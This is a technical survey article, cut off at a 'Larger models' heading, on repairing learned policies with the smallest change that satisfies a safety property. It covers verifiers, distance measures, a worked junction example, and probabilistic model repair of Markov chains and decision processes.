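# Repairing a learned policy with the smallest change that makes it satisfy a safety property

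## Learned policies, safety properties and the repair problem

Policy repair is the task of changing an existing decision rule so that it satisfies a safety requirement it has violated, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. The rule is usually produced by machine learning. Examples include a neural network that steers a car, a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot which way to turn, and a language model that chooses the next step in a task. Such rules can work well almost everywhere and still fail in a few situations that training did not cover, and their owners would generally rather remove the fault than start again. Policy repair draws on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and formal verification, where a program proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Most of its vocabulary comes from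 these two fields.

### Policies and the chains they induce

A policy, or controller, maps what a system observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Researchers usually model the system's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It normally also has a reward function, which matters for training and much less for safety. "Markov" means the model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

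The benchmark Frozen Lake is a small instance. An agent has to cross a 4×4 sheet of ice without falling into a hole. It picks one of four directions, moves that way about one time in three, and otherwise slides to one side. The squares are the states and the directions are the actions. The MDP leaves open which direction the agent picks on each square, and a policy $\pi$ settles that. Once it does, only chance remains, and the MDP collapses into a Markov chain, whose transition probabilities Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, write as

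$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

According to *COOL-MC* (2026), this induced chain captures all the observable behaviour of the policy: the states it visits, the transitions it takes and the probability of every outcome. Repair is awkward because changing the policy at one state alters only that state's row of the chain, while the probability of an accident from the starting state depends on the rows of all the states along the way.

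A language model can also serve as a policy. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turned each state of Frozen Lake and similar tasks into a prompt, sent it to an open model, and parsed the reply into an action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. This gave them an ordinary policy, which induces a chain in the usual way.

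### Four kinds of specification

A specification states the required behaviour precisely enough for a program to check it. The simplest kind lists inputs and the output each must produce. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an image classifier that labels a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The specification pairs each listed photograph, including this one, with its correct label. For a controller, each entry would pair an observation with an acceptable action.

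Because sensors are noisy, many specifications cover a region of inputs rather than one exact reading. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that measures distances with lidar, can go forward, left or right, and has an obstacle directly ahead. The region $X$ contains every reading within a fixed margin of the nominal one, and the requirement is that "forward" never gets the highest score anywhere in $X$. In general, such a property is a pair $(X, Y)$, where $Y$ is the set of allowed outputs, and a network $f$ satisfies it when $f(x) \in Y$ for all $x \in X$. Testing cannot establish the property because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

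Lists and regions both constrain single decisions, but a collision often results from several. The requirement may instead be that the system never reaches an unsafe state, meaning that from every permitted starting state, the state $s_t$ lies outside the unsafe set at every later time $t$. This property concerns the closed loop of policy and environment, in which each action changes what the policy sees next. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with a car heading for a cliff. The car must slow down long before the edge, because at some point no action will save it. The states from which a violation is unavoidable form the losing set.

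When chance plays a part, it may be impossible for any policy to guarantee that an unsafe state is never reached. The specification then bounds the probability of reaching one: $\Pr_\pi(\text{reach an unsafe state}) \le \varepsilon$. Gross and colleagues give the example of a risk below 0.1. In a finite chain, "never" is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. A probabilistic model checker, a program that analyses such chains, computes the probability, which can then be compared with any bound. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a policy that meets the requirement to reach its goal with probability at least 0.8 but violates it when the threshold is raised to 0.9.

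### Verifiers, counterexamples and guarantees

A verifier tries to prove that a policy satisfies a specification. If the proof fails because the policy violates the specification, the verifier may return a counterexample, which is a specific input or run that breaks the requirement. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat the search for a faulty input as a minimisation problem. They score each output with a function that is non-negative exactly when the output is acceptable, then look for the input in the region with the lowest score. If that score is non-negative, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the input is the worst counterexample. A policy can crash occasionally and still meet a 1% limit on the probability of a crash, so proving a violation of such a limit requires a set of crashing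 runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

Real verifiers often give a third answer, "unknown", because verifying neural networks is NP-hard and tools run out of time. The field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the closed loop, a verifier typically computes a set that contains every state the system can reach and some that it can't. The system is safe if this set avoids all unsafe states, but the policy may still be safe if it doesn't (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*). An owner who repairs every policy that fails certification will therefore sometimes change one that was already safe.

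Rounding adds a smaller difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that whether an input very close to the edge of a property counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of how a computer runs the network. This is relevant to repair because the smallest change tends to leave the policy right at that edge.

A repair method is sound if every policy it returns satisfies the specification, though a sound method may fail to return one. It is complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists in the class it searches. Completeness always depends on that class, and sometimes also on the verifier. Kresse and colleagues, for example, prove their procedure complete only relative to the enlarged set of reachable states, and only if the search is exhaustive. The literature also applies both terms to verifiers. Boetius and colleagues, for instance, call a search for counterexamples complete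 if it finds one whenever one exists.

### How a ReLU network divides its input space

Several of the strongest guarantees rely on the structure of ReLU networks, a common type of network. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes $\max(0, z)$, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any given input, some units are active and the rest output zero. If that activation pattern is held fixed, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which has flat sides like a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart.

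Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units,

$$z_1 = x_1 + 2x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \max(0, z_1) + \max(0, z_2),$$

and the specification requires $0 \le y \le 2$. Each unit can be on or off, and the square of possible inputs splits into four regions. Where both units are on, $y = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The input (0.9, 0.9) lies there and gives 2.6, a counterexample. Nearby points in the same region fail too, since an affine function does not jump. The region has corners at (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the output is 0, 1.5, 2 and 3. An affine function takes its extreme values at corners, so these four numbers tell the whole story for infinitely many inputs. The other three regions contain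 no violation.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, and gives an example of a small network that has anywhere from three to seven regions depending on the definition. Fu and Li define linear regions by activation patterns.

### The repair template

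With these pieces in place, the repair problem takes one line. Given an old policy $\pi$, a specification $\varphi$ that it violates, a distance $d$ and an allowed class $\Pi$ of policies, solve

$$\min_{\pi'} \; d(\pi, \pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi' \models \varphi, \quad \pi' \in \Pi,$$

where $\pi' \models \varphi$ means that the new policy satisfies the specification. Methods differ in what they put in each slot. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, fill in all of them for a neural controller that they test on a model of a four-wheeled car. Their specification has two parts: the controller must act safely at one known counterexample state, and it must remain safe on a set of states for which a proof already exists. The allowed class keeps the architecture and permits changes in only one layer. The distance is the size of the change in that layer's weights.

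Other papers define the size of a change differently. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most $k$ weights is enough, instead of looking for the minimum change. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) measures distance by the probability that the old and new networks disagree on an input, rather than by their weights. Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. A repair can either keep a cell's action or replace it with another from a finite list.

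The template makes the specification a hard constraint, but preserves everything else the owners valued in the old policy only by minimising the distance from it. If the distance is a poor measure of behaviour, even a minimal repair can lose behaviour they valued. Santa Cruz and colleagues guard against one such loss by writing the existing safety proof into the specification. If no policy in $\Pi$ satisfies $\varphi$, the owners must widen the class or relax the requirement.

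### Retraining and runtime filters

The obvious alternative to repair is to retrain the policy with the failures added to the data. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that this can take days or weeks even for a modest image network, that the original data may be private or lost, and that the new network may contain new faults. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of corrected examples, takes less computation but can make the network worse at what it had already learned. Fu and Li note that neither method guarantees that the listed failures will be fixed. When there are several safety properties, according to Santa Cruz and colleagues, repeated training and checking can cycle, with each round restoring one property and breaking another. These critics all propose alternatives to retraining, and their objections concern guarantees more than average quality. A retrained policy may well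 be better overall, but nothing in retraining itself keeps the new policy close to the old one.

A runtime filter, or shield, leaves the policy unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that either gives the policy a list of safe actions before each decision or checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the system takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. When their shield checks a chosen action, it allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$ and otherwise substitutes a fallback such as braking. Limiting the risk of each step does not by itself limit the risk of a whole run, so Goodall and Belardinelli choose per-step thresholds that sum to no more than the risk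 allowed for the run.

Shields need a model of the environment accurate enough to calculate these risks, and they have to stay active. In the experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies trained with a shield committed more violations once it was removed than policies trained without one. Kresse and colleagues also observe that a shield that blocks only actions leading directly to an unsafe state can act too late, because the decisive mistake may have come many steps earlier.

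The distinction between a filter and a repair is not always clear. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, freeze a driving policy and add a correction that switches on only in states where the original would eventually fail but a safe return is still possible. They count this as editing the policy. They object that ordinary filters check whether an action is hazardous but not whether the original policy can cope with the state that follows. In simulated city driving, their edit cut safety incidents by 48%.

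### The junction example

A small artificial example illustrates the definitions with numbers. A vehicle starts every episode at junction A and tries to reach a goal. Two other junctions, B1 and B2, are on routes it sometimes takes.

| State | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | current action | B1 with probability 0.04, B2 with probability 0.04, goal with probability 0.92 |
| A | detour | never crashes |
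| B1 or B2 | current action | crashes with probability 0.5 |
| B1 or B2 | brake | never crashes |

The existing policy takes the current action everywhere. The specification allows a crash in at most 1% of episodes, $\Pr_\pi(\text{crash}) \le 0.01$. Under the existing policy there are exactly two ways to crash, one through each of the B junctions, and

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{crash}) = 0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.$$

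The policy crashes four times as often as the specification permits, and either route alone, at 0.02, is enough to break the limit.

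## What counts as a minimal change

The vehicle in the junction example crashes in 4% of episodes, but its specification allows only 1%. Its owners could make it take the detour at A, brake at B1 and B2, or do some of each. The repair template selects the option closest to the old policy, so the outcome depends on how they measure closeness. Researchers have measured closeness on a network's weights, on the actions a policy chooses, and on how often those choices come up in use.

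### Distances between weights

A repair of a neural network adds a change $\delta_i$ to each weight $w_i$, with $\delta_i = 0$ for the weights it leaves alone. Three standard ways to size the whole change are the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the largest entry, or L∞ norm:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

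The L1, L2 and L∞ norms favour different edits. Suppose that on an input where the policy violates the property, an output equals $2w_1 + w_2$ and has to rise by 1. The smallest edit in L1 raises only $w_1$, the more influential weight, by 0.5. The smallest in L2 raises $w_1$ by 0.4 and $w_2$ by 0.2, and the smallest in L∞ raises both by a third. Another measure counts the weights that change, regardless of how far each one moves. Raising $w_1$ by 0.5 then ties with raising $w_2$ by 1.

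*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines the repair problem for any norm, and includes a toy network in which the smallest repair also depends on how many layers may change. On the input 1, the network's two outputs are 11 and −11, and the specification requires the first to be smaller than the second. The smallest repair has an L1 size of 2.21 if only one layer may change and 2.11 if two may change.

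### Distances between policies

Other distances ignore the weights and compare choices. Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2023), in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, study games in which a player must reach a target whatever an opponent does. A strategy assigns one move to each position the player controls, like a policy that never randomises. The distance between two strategies is the number of positions where they differ:

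$$\text{dist}(\sigma, \sigma') = |\{s : \sigma(s) \neq \sigma'(s)\}|.$$

A policy that randomises needs a finer measure. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, use the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others in a given state:

$$W(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)|.$$

$W(s)$ is the amount of probability that a repair moves between actions in state $s$. If the repair changes the probability of turning left from 0.9 to 0.6 and of turning right from 0.1 to 0.4, then $W(s) = 0.3$. For policies that don't randomise, $W(s)$ is 1 where the action changes and 0 elsewhere. Averaging $W(s)$ over all states, with any choice of weights, gives one number for the whole policy. Equal weights give the fraction of states where the action changes, if the policies don't randomise. Weighting each state by how often it is visited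 measures how much the policy's behaviour changes in use. KL divergence can replace $W$ in the same average.

A distance weighted by state visits depends on which policy's visits are counted. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) compare policies from separate training runs and weight each state by how often those policies visit it, so the policies need to agree only in the states they visit. They point out that the measure can then use different weights for different algorithms. Repair has a similar problem. If the weights come from the old policy's visits, a state that only the repaired policy reaches has weight zero, and the distance doesn't measure what the policy does there. Changes in states that the repaired policy no longer visits are left out if its visits are used instead.

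### Three repairs of the junction policy

Let $d$ be the probability that the repaired policy takes the detour at A, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the probabilities that it brakes at B1 and B2. The old policy has zero for all three. The crash probability is

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = 0.02\,(1-d)\,\big[(1-b_1) + (1-b_2)\big].$$

Suppose the policy must commit to one action at each junction, and the owners measure a repair by the number of states it changes. Braking at only one of the B junctions is not enough. The detour at A removes the whole risk with one change, so it is the minimal repair. But every episode starts at A, so the detour reroutes all of them, including the 92% that used to run straight to the goal.

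If the owners weight each change by how often the old policy visits that state, the order reverses. The vehicle passes A once in every episode and each B junction in 4% of them, so the detour counts as 1 and braking at both B junctions counts as 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Braking changes two states and affects 8% of episodes.

The owners might instead let the policy randomise and minimise the sum of squared changes in probability, $d^2 + b_1^2 + b_2^2$. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total, which favours spreading the repair across states. The two B junctions are identical and get the same probability $b$, which reduces the specification to $(1-d)(1-b) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$. The minimum is at $d \approx 0.72$ and $b \approx 0.11$. This repair alters all three states and sends about 72% of episodes on the detour.

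| Repair | States changed | Change weighted by visits | Sum of squared changes | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour at A | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Brake at B1 and B2 | 2 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Mixture at all three | 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Each repair is the smallest by only one of the three measures, so "the minimal repair" is undefined until someone chooses a distance. Most owners would probably choose the brakes, because they care how journeys go and that repair would leave most journeys unchanged. That is a reason to weight the distance by how often the policy visits each state, but it isn't part of the template.

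Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023) consider two further distances in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*. One depends on how early two strategies first diverge, and the other is the largest number of changed decisions on any single run. At the junctions, the brakes are the smaller change under the first distance because they act one step later than the detour. The two repairs tie under the second because no run passes through both B1 and B2.

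### The argument from small change to preserved behaviour

The case for choosing the closest repair depends on three premises: the old policy was good apart from its fault, a policy that behaves much like it will keep most of what made it good, and a small distance on the chosen measure means similar behaviour.

A policy that fails in one situation its training missed may also fail in others that nobody has found yet, and a repair that stays close to the old policy will tend to keep those faults. Owners who want a repair instead of a replacement usually assume that the old policy was good, and the possibility of undiscovered faults makes that assumption weaker than it looks.

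Gaillard and colleagues note that a strategy may have been built to save cost or avoid certain states as well as to win, and they assume that a slightly modified strategy will keep some or all of these properties. They solved random games, replaced about one target in five, and compared repairing the old strategy with computing a new one. In games with 200 positions, the repaired strategy differed from the old one in 10.9 positions on average, and the new strategy differed in 37.2. Across all game sizes, repaired strategies were roughly two to four times closer to the old ones than new strategies were. The experiment shows that solving a game from scratch produces a strategy far from the old one even when a closer solution exists. It doesn't test the assumption, because they measured distance and not which properties survived. A single changed action can break a property that depends on a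 few critical states.

They also argue that engineers can probably check a strategy more easily if it resembles one they have already validated, and that modifying an installed strategy is likely to take less work than installing a new one. In *Towards Strategy Repair for Adjustable Autonomy* (2024), the same researchers add that a machine may have hardware tailored to its original actions, and they describe a rescue robot on a noisy radio link, where the control centre needs to send only the differences. The number of changed states is the right distance for the robot because it determines the length of the message. It can be misleading for validation, because the detour at A changes only one state but engineers would have to re-check every journey.

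The remaining premise, that small distance means similar behaviour, depends on the measure. If the action probabilities change only slightly in every state, the places the policy goes can change only so much. *Tracking Drift* (2026) includes a standard bound,

$$\|d^{\pi} - d^{\pi'}\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s \|\pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\|_1,$$

where $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy visits and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99. A change of 0.01 in every state could then shift the visits by up to 0.99, about half the largest shift possible, because small deviations can add up over a long run.

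A small difference in how often two policies visit each state does not bound the difference in their actions. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) explains that if the next state doesn't depend on the action, two policies can act differently and still visit the same states equally often. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) reports a related failure in a grid world called Key Action, where a distance based on visits did not capture how two policies differed. Comparing only where a robot goes could therefore miss a change in its actions.

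### From small weight changes to similar behaviour

Many of the methods with proofs minimise a change in weights, and the last premise is hardest to defend for them. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, partly because reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged (*Model Merging*, 2026). In the two-unit network from Fu and Li, swapping the units exchanges the weights (1, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 0). This is an L1 change of 10 that alters no output, yet it is much larger than the toy repairs, which have sizes of 2.11 and 2.21.

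Rescaling has the same effect. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number preserves the function. Rescaling also changes how much a small edit does. If we divide the incoming weights of Fu and Li's first unit by 100 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100, adding 0.01 to its constant term raises its contribution by 1 instead of 0.01 when the unit is active. Weight distance therefore depends partly on how training happened to arrange the network.

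For a fixed network, a small enough edit to the weights has only a small effect on the output scores. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive exact formulas for the smallest change in a single layer's weights that can produce a given change in output. But a controller usually takes the action with the highest score, so when two actions are nearly tied, a slight change in scores can change which one it takes. Schaul and colleagues found that in a typical agent learning Atari games, one update to the weights changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates that much change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. A training method that widens the gaps between action scores substantially reduced the switching.

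Language models provide more extreme cases. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying a single one of LLaMA2-13B's 13 billion weights by four made the model produce nonsense, while altering randomly chosen weights of the same type had no noticeable effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that training only 100 of a model's roughly one billion weights reduced its accuracy on a set of school science questions from 60.65% to 25.30%, the level of random guessing. The training loss went down, so an owner who checked only the examples used for the edit would have seen an improvement. These results argue most strongly against using the number of changed weights as the measure of distance, because it doesn't limit how far each weight moves.

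Tiny changes can also grow if training continues after the edit. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a perturbation of $10^{-5}$ to the weights at a sensitive point in training altered 35.7% of the model's top predictions 200 steps later, while its average loss stayed close to that of the unperturbed run. The extra steps amplified the difference, so the result doesn't measure the effect of an edit alone, but it suggests a risk in resuming training after a repair.

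Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether weight change predicts lost abilities. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothes, then trained it further only on telling odd digits from even ones, and recorded how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. The L1 size of the weight change explained 34% of the variation in this decline, as some large changes did no harm and some small ones did a lot. Two finer measures of weight change explained 58%, and KL divergence between the old and new outputs explained 96%.

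An owner has reason to prefer the closest repair only if ranking repairs by distance roughly matches ranking them by how much behaviour they preserve, and even a good correlation between the two doesn't guarantee that. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* prefers a repair of size 2.11 to one of 2.21 on the grounds that it affects the network's behaviour less, but so small a difference in L1 size is very weak evidence of that. Distances measured on outputs can also misrank repairs. In language models, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found some negative correlations, though with only six models in each comparison. It seems safest to treat a small weight change as a convenient target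 for the search and to measure the effect on behaviour separately.

### When several repairs are equally small

There can be more than one minimal repair. Suppose the junction policy may randomise and the owners weight changes by visits. The smallest repairs then leave A unchanged and have braking probabilities at B1 and B2 that add up to 1.5. For example, the vehicle could brake with probability 0.75 at both junctions, or always at B1 and half the time at B2. All of these repairs are at distance 0.06 from the original policy and give a crash probability of exactly 1%, so the owners need a second criterion, such as travel time, to choose between them.

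The average of two acceptable repairs can be unacceptable. Taking the detour with probability 0.75 and never braking meets the limit exactly, as does never taking the detour and braking with probability 0.75 at each B junction. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives 0.375 for the detour and for braking at each B junction, which raises the crash probability to about 1.56%, above the limit. The set of safe policies is therefore not convex, so two repairs that are far apart can tie for closest to the original policy, even under the squared distance.

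*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, November 2026) reports a small edit that fixed a policy without restoring the original. Crayton gave a mid-sized open language model the weights of small networks that play repeated two-player games. Each network had 1,218 weights and one planted fault, which made it choose the wrong action in one state of its strategy. Undoing the fault took two weight changes, one to remove support for the wrong action and one to add support for the right action. Crayton could calculate the best possible score against the given opponents exactly, and counted a repair as successful only if the network reached it.

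The model succeeded in 4 of 18 attempts, and its median patch changed one weight. All four successes were single edits that produced a different optimal policy from the one Crayton had started with. Each changed fewer weights than restoring the original policy would have. As Crayton observes, more than one policy is optimal, so a test that compared patches with the reference edit would have rejected these four valid repairs. The repairs are enough for an owner who cares only about the score, but they are not guaranteed to preserve other behavior that a different owner might have valued in the original.

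The instructions mentioned a change "in one output", and Crayton suspected that "one" led the model to make patches that were too small. Rewording the prompt raised the median patch size to two weights, but the model succeeded in only 2 of 18 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 4 and 2 successes means little. Crayton concludes that choosing the two new values is the hard part. An automatic search starting from the faulty network did no better. After 10,000 exact evaluations, it had repaired one of six networks, and it had changed every weight to do so.

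### Repairs at the edge of the specification

The mixed repair of the junction policy crashes in exactly 1% of episodes, the most the limit allows, because it is the closest policy that meets the limit. If it crashed in only 0.8%, the owners could move its action probabilities slightly back towards the old ones, reducing the distance while still meeting the limit. The same reasoning applies whenever a policy can change by arbitrarily small amounts and both the distance and the specified quantity vary smoothly, which is typical of repairs that adjust weights.

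A policy that only just satisfies its specification has no margin for error in the model. If the vehicle reaches each B junction with probability 0.05 instead of the modeled 0.04, the mixture crashes in 1.25% of episodes and violates its specification.

Owners can protect themselves by repairing to a stricter limit than the one they need, but this requires a larger change. Aiming for 0.5% at the junctions raises the smallest squared change from 0.54 to 0.76 and the probability of the detour from 0.72 to 0.87. In the toy network with outputs 11 and −11, the single-layer repair uses a change of 2.21 to lower the first output by 22.1, which leaves it 0.1 below the second. At the same rate, leaving it 1 below would take a change of 2.30.

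When the policy must choose one action per state, a repair can leave a safety margin without any extra change. The detour repair and the braking repair both bring the crash probability to zero, because no available choice of one action per state gives a crash probability between 0 and 0.02. Neither repair would need to change if the vehicle reached each B junction with probability 0.05.

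## Repair of probabilistic models and policies

The mixed repair of the junction policy came from writing the crash probability as a formula and then finding the smallest change that brings it down to 1%. *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2011) turned this kind of calculation into a general method for Markov chains, and later researchers extended it to larger models and to models with choices. The method can guarantee that the repaired model meets the specification, but the real system may still violate it, because the model may be wrong and because a policy's owner cannot make some of the changes.

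### Model repair for Markov chains

Bartocci and colleagues start with a chain with transition matrix $P$, a limit $b$ on the probability of reaching a bad state, and a list of states whose transitions the owner can adjust. The repaired chain has transition matrix $P + Z$, where $Z$ contains the adjustments and its entries are linear combinations of parameters $v_1, \dots, v_r$. Each row of $Z$ sums to zero, so any probability that one transition gains comes from other transitions out of the same state.

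The next step is to express the probability of reaching the bad state in terms of the parameters. A program can do this with three rules. It multiplies the probabilities of steps that follow one another, adds those of alternatives, and replaces a loop of probability $x$ with $1/(1-x)$, which accounts for going round it any number of times. The result, $f(v)$, is a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The smallest repair then solves

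$$\min_v \; \sum_k w_k v_k^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(v) \le b, \quad 0 < P_{ij} + Z_{ij} < 1 \text{ for every adjusted transition.}$$

The weights $w_k$ let the owner penalize some adjustments more than others. Bartocci and colleagues use a standard numerical solver that starts from $v = 0$, the unrepaired chain. Such solvers search for a local minimum, so a smaller repair may exist, and ruling that out requires a separate check.

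### A die that must show 1 less often

The worked example simulates a die with a fair coin. The first toss chooses between faces 1 to 3 and faces 4 to 6. For faces 1 to 3, the second toss leads either towards face 1 or towards faces 2 and 3. If it leads towards faces 2 and 3, a third toss chooses between them. If it leads towards face 1, a third toss either gives face 1 or sends the procedure back to the second toss. Faces 4 to 6 work the same way, and every face has probability 1/6.

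The specification allows face 1 a probability of at most 1/8. To meet it, the owner may bias three coins, one for each stage. Let $a$ be the probability that the first toss goes towards face 1, $b$ the same for the second toss, and $c$ the probability that the third toss sends the procedure back. Then

$$\Pr(1) = \frac{ab(1-c)}{1-bc}, \qquad a = \tfrac12 + v_1, \quad b = \tfrac12 + v_2, \quad c = \tfrac12 + v_3.$$

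With fair coins this is $\frac{1/8}{3/4} = \frac16$. Bartocci and colleagues solve the problem twice, once with equal weights and once with weights of 10, 5 and 1, which penalize changes to the first coin most heavily.

| | Fair coins | Equal weights | Weights 10, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss goes towards face 1 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.488 |
| Second toss goes towards face 1 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.466 |
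| Third toss sends the procedure back | 0.5 | 0.530 | 0.606 |
| Probability of face 1 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Probabilities of faces 2 and 3 | 0.167 each | 0.157 and 0.176 | 0.143 and 0.220 |
| Probability of faces 4 to 6 together | 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.512 |

Both repairs meet the limit exactly. The unequal weights put most of the change on the third coin, which has a low weight. But that coin also decides between faces 2 and 3, so the probability of one of them rises from 0.167 to 0.220, although the specification doesn't cover that face. The weights reflect how much the owner minds adjusting each coin, not how much the owner minds the effects on other faces.

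### What the formulation rules out

Because the inequalities are strict, a repair can't add or remove transitions in the chain. This excludes two natural repairs in the junction example and leaves only the mixture. Always taking the detour at A would remove the transitions from A to B1 and B2, and always braking would remove the transitions from the B junctions to a crash. This kind of repair can make an accident rarer but never impossible, because any path to the bad state that exists before the repair still has a positive probability afterwards.

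Bartocci and colleagues also prove that the repaired chain is ε-bisimilar to the original, where ε is the largest change to any transition probability. Roughly, the two chains match step by step to within ε. For the die, ε is 0.056 with equal weights and 0.106 with unequal ones. Small differences can still add up over a long run. Suppose a system crashes with probability 0.01 at each step, finishes safely with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays where it is. Moving 0.005 of probability from finishing to crashing raises its chance of eventually crashing from 50% to 75%.

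Sometimes no repair exists. In one of their examples, a chain has a single adjustable parameter $v$ and reaches the bad states with probability

$$\frac{8v^2 + 2}{4v^2 + 3}.$$

This equals 2/3 at $v = 0$ and increases as $v$ moves in either direction, so the unrepaired chain already has the lowest value and no repair can meet a limit below 2/3. A solver's failure to find a repair from one starting point doesn't prove that none exists, since it might succeed from another. Bartocci and colleagues prove it with Lagrange duality, a standard optimisation technique.

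### Models in which choices remain open

*Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) extends the method to models that leave some choices open. Its test case is a computer virus spreading through a 3×3 grid of machines, modelled with 809 states. Whether each attack gets past a machine's defences is random, but the model does not specify which neighbouring machine is attacked next. The specification must hold for every possible attack strategy, so it is enough to check the worst one.

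Under any fixed strategy, the model is a Markov chain with its own rational function of the parameters. The worst strategy can change with the parameters, so the repair has to limit the largest of many such functions. The best parameter values may also be irrational, so a program that works with exact fractions can't represent them. For example, if an accident requires two independent failures, each with probability $p$, and the limit on its probability is 1/8, the largest acceptable $p$ is $1/\sqrt{8}$.

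Chen and colleagues use approximations instead. One method divides the space of parameter values into boxes and tries to prove that the specification holds everywhere in a box or nowhere in it. It keeps splitting the undecided boxes until they fill less than a chosen fraction of the space. The smallest change that reaches a corner of a box where the specification holds gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest repair, and the smallest change that reaches a corner of any box not ruled out gives a lower bound. Their other methods sample parameter values at random, score each by the size of the change plus a large penalty if it violates the specification, and move towards values with lower scores.

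In the virus model, the worst strategy needed an average of 16 attacks to infect the machine in the opposite corner, and the specification required at least 20. The repair could raise two detection probabilities from 0.5, one for ordinary machines and one for the barrier machines between the two parts of the network. The box method took two minutes and raised both by about 0.1, which gave a cost-function value of 0.02044. The best of the sampling methods took about four to six seconds and found repairs with values between 0.02000 and 0.02040. Both approaches check the specification before accepting a repair, so the faster method's repairs also satisfy it. But sampling gives no lower bound, so the owner can't tell how much smaller a repair could be.

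### Larger models

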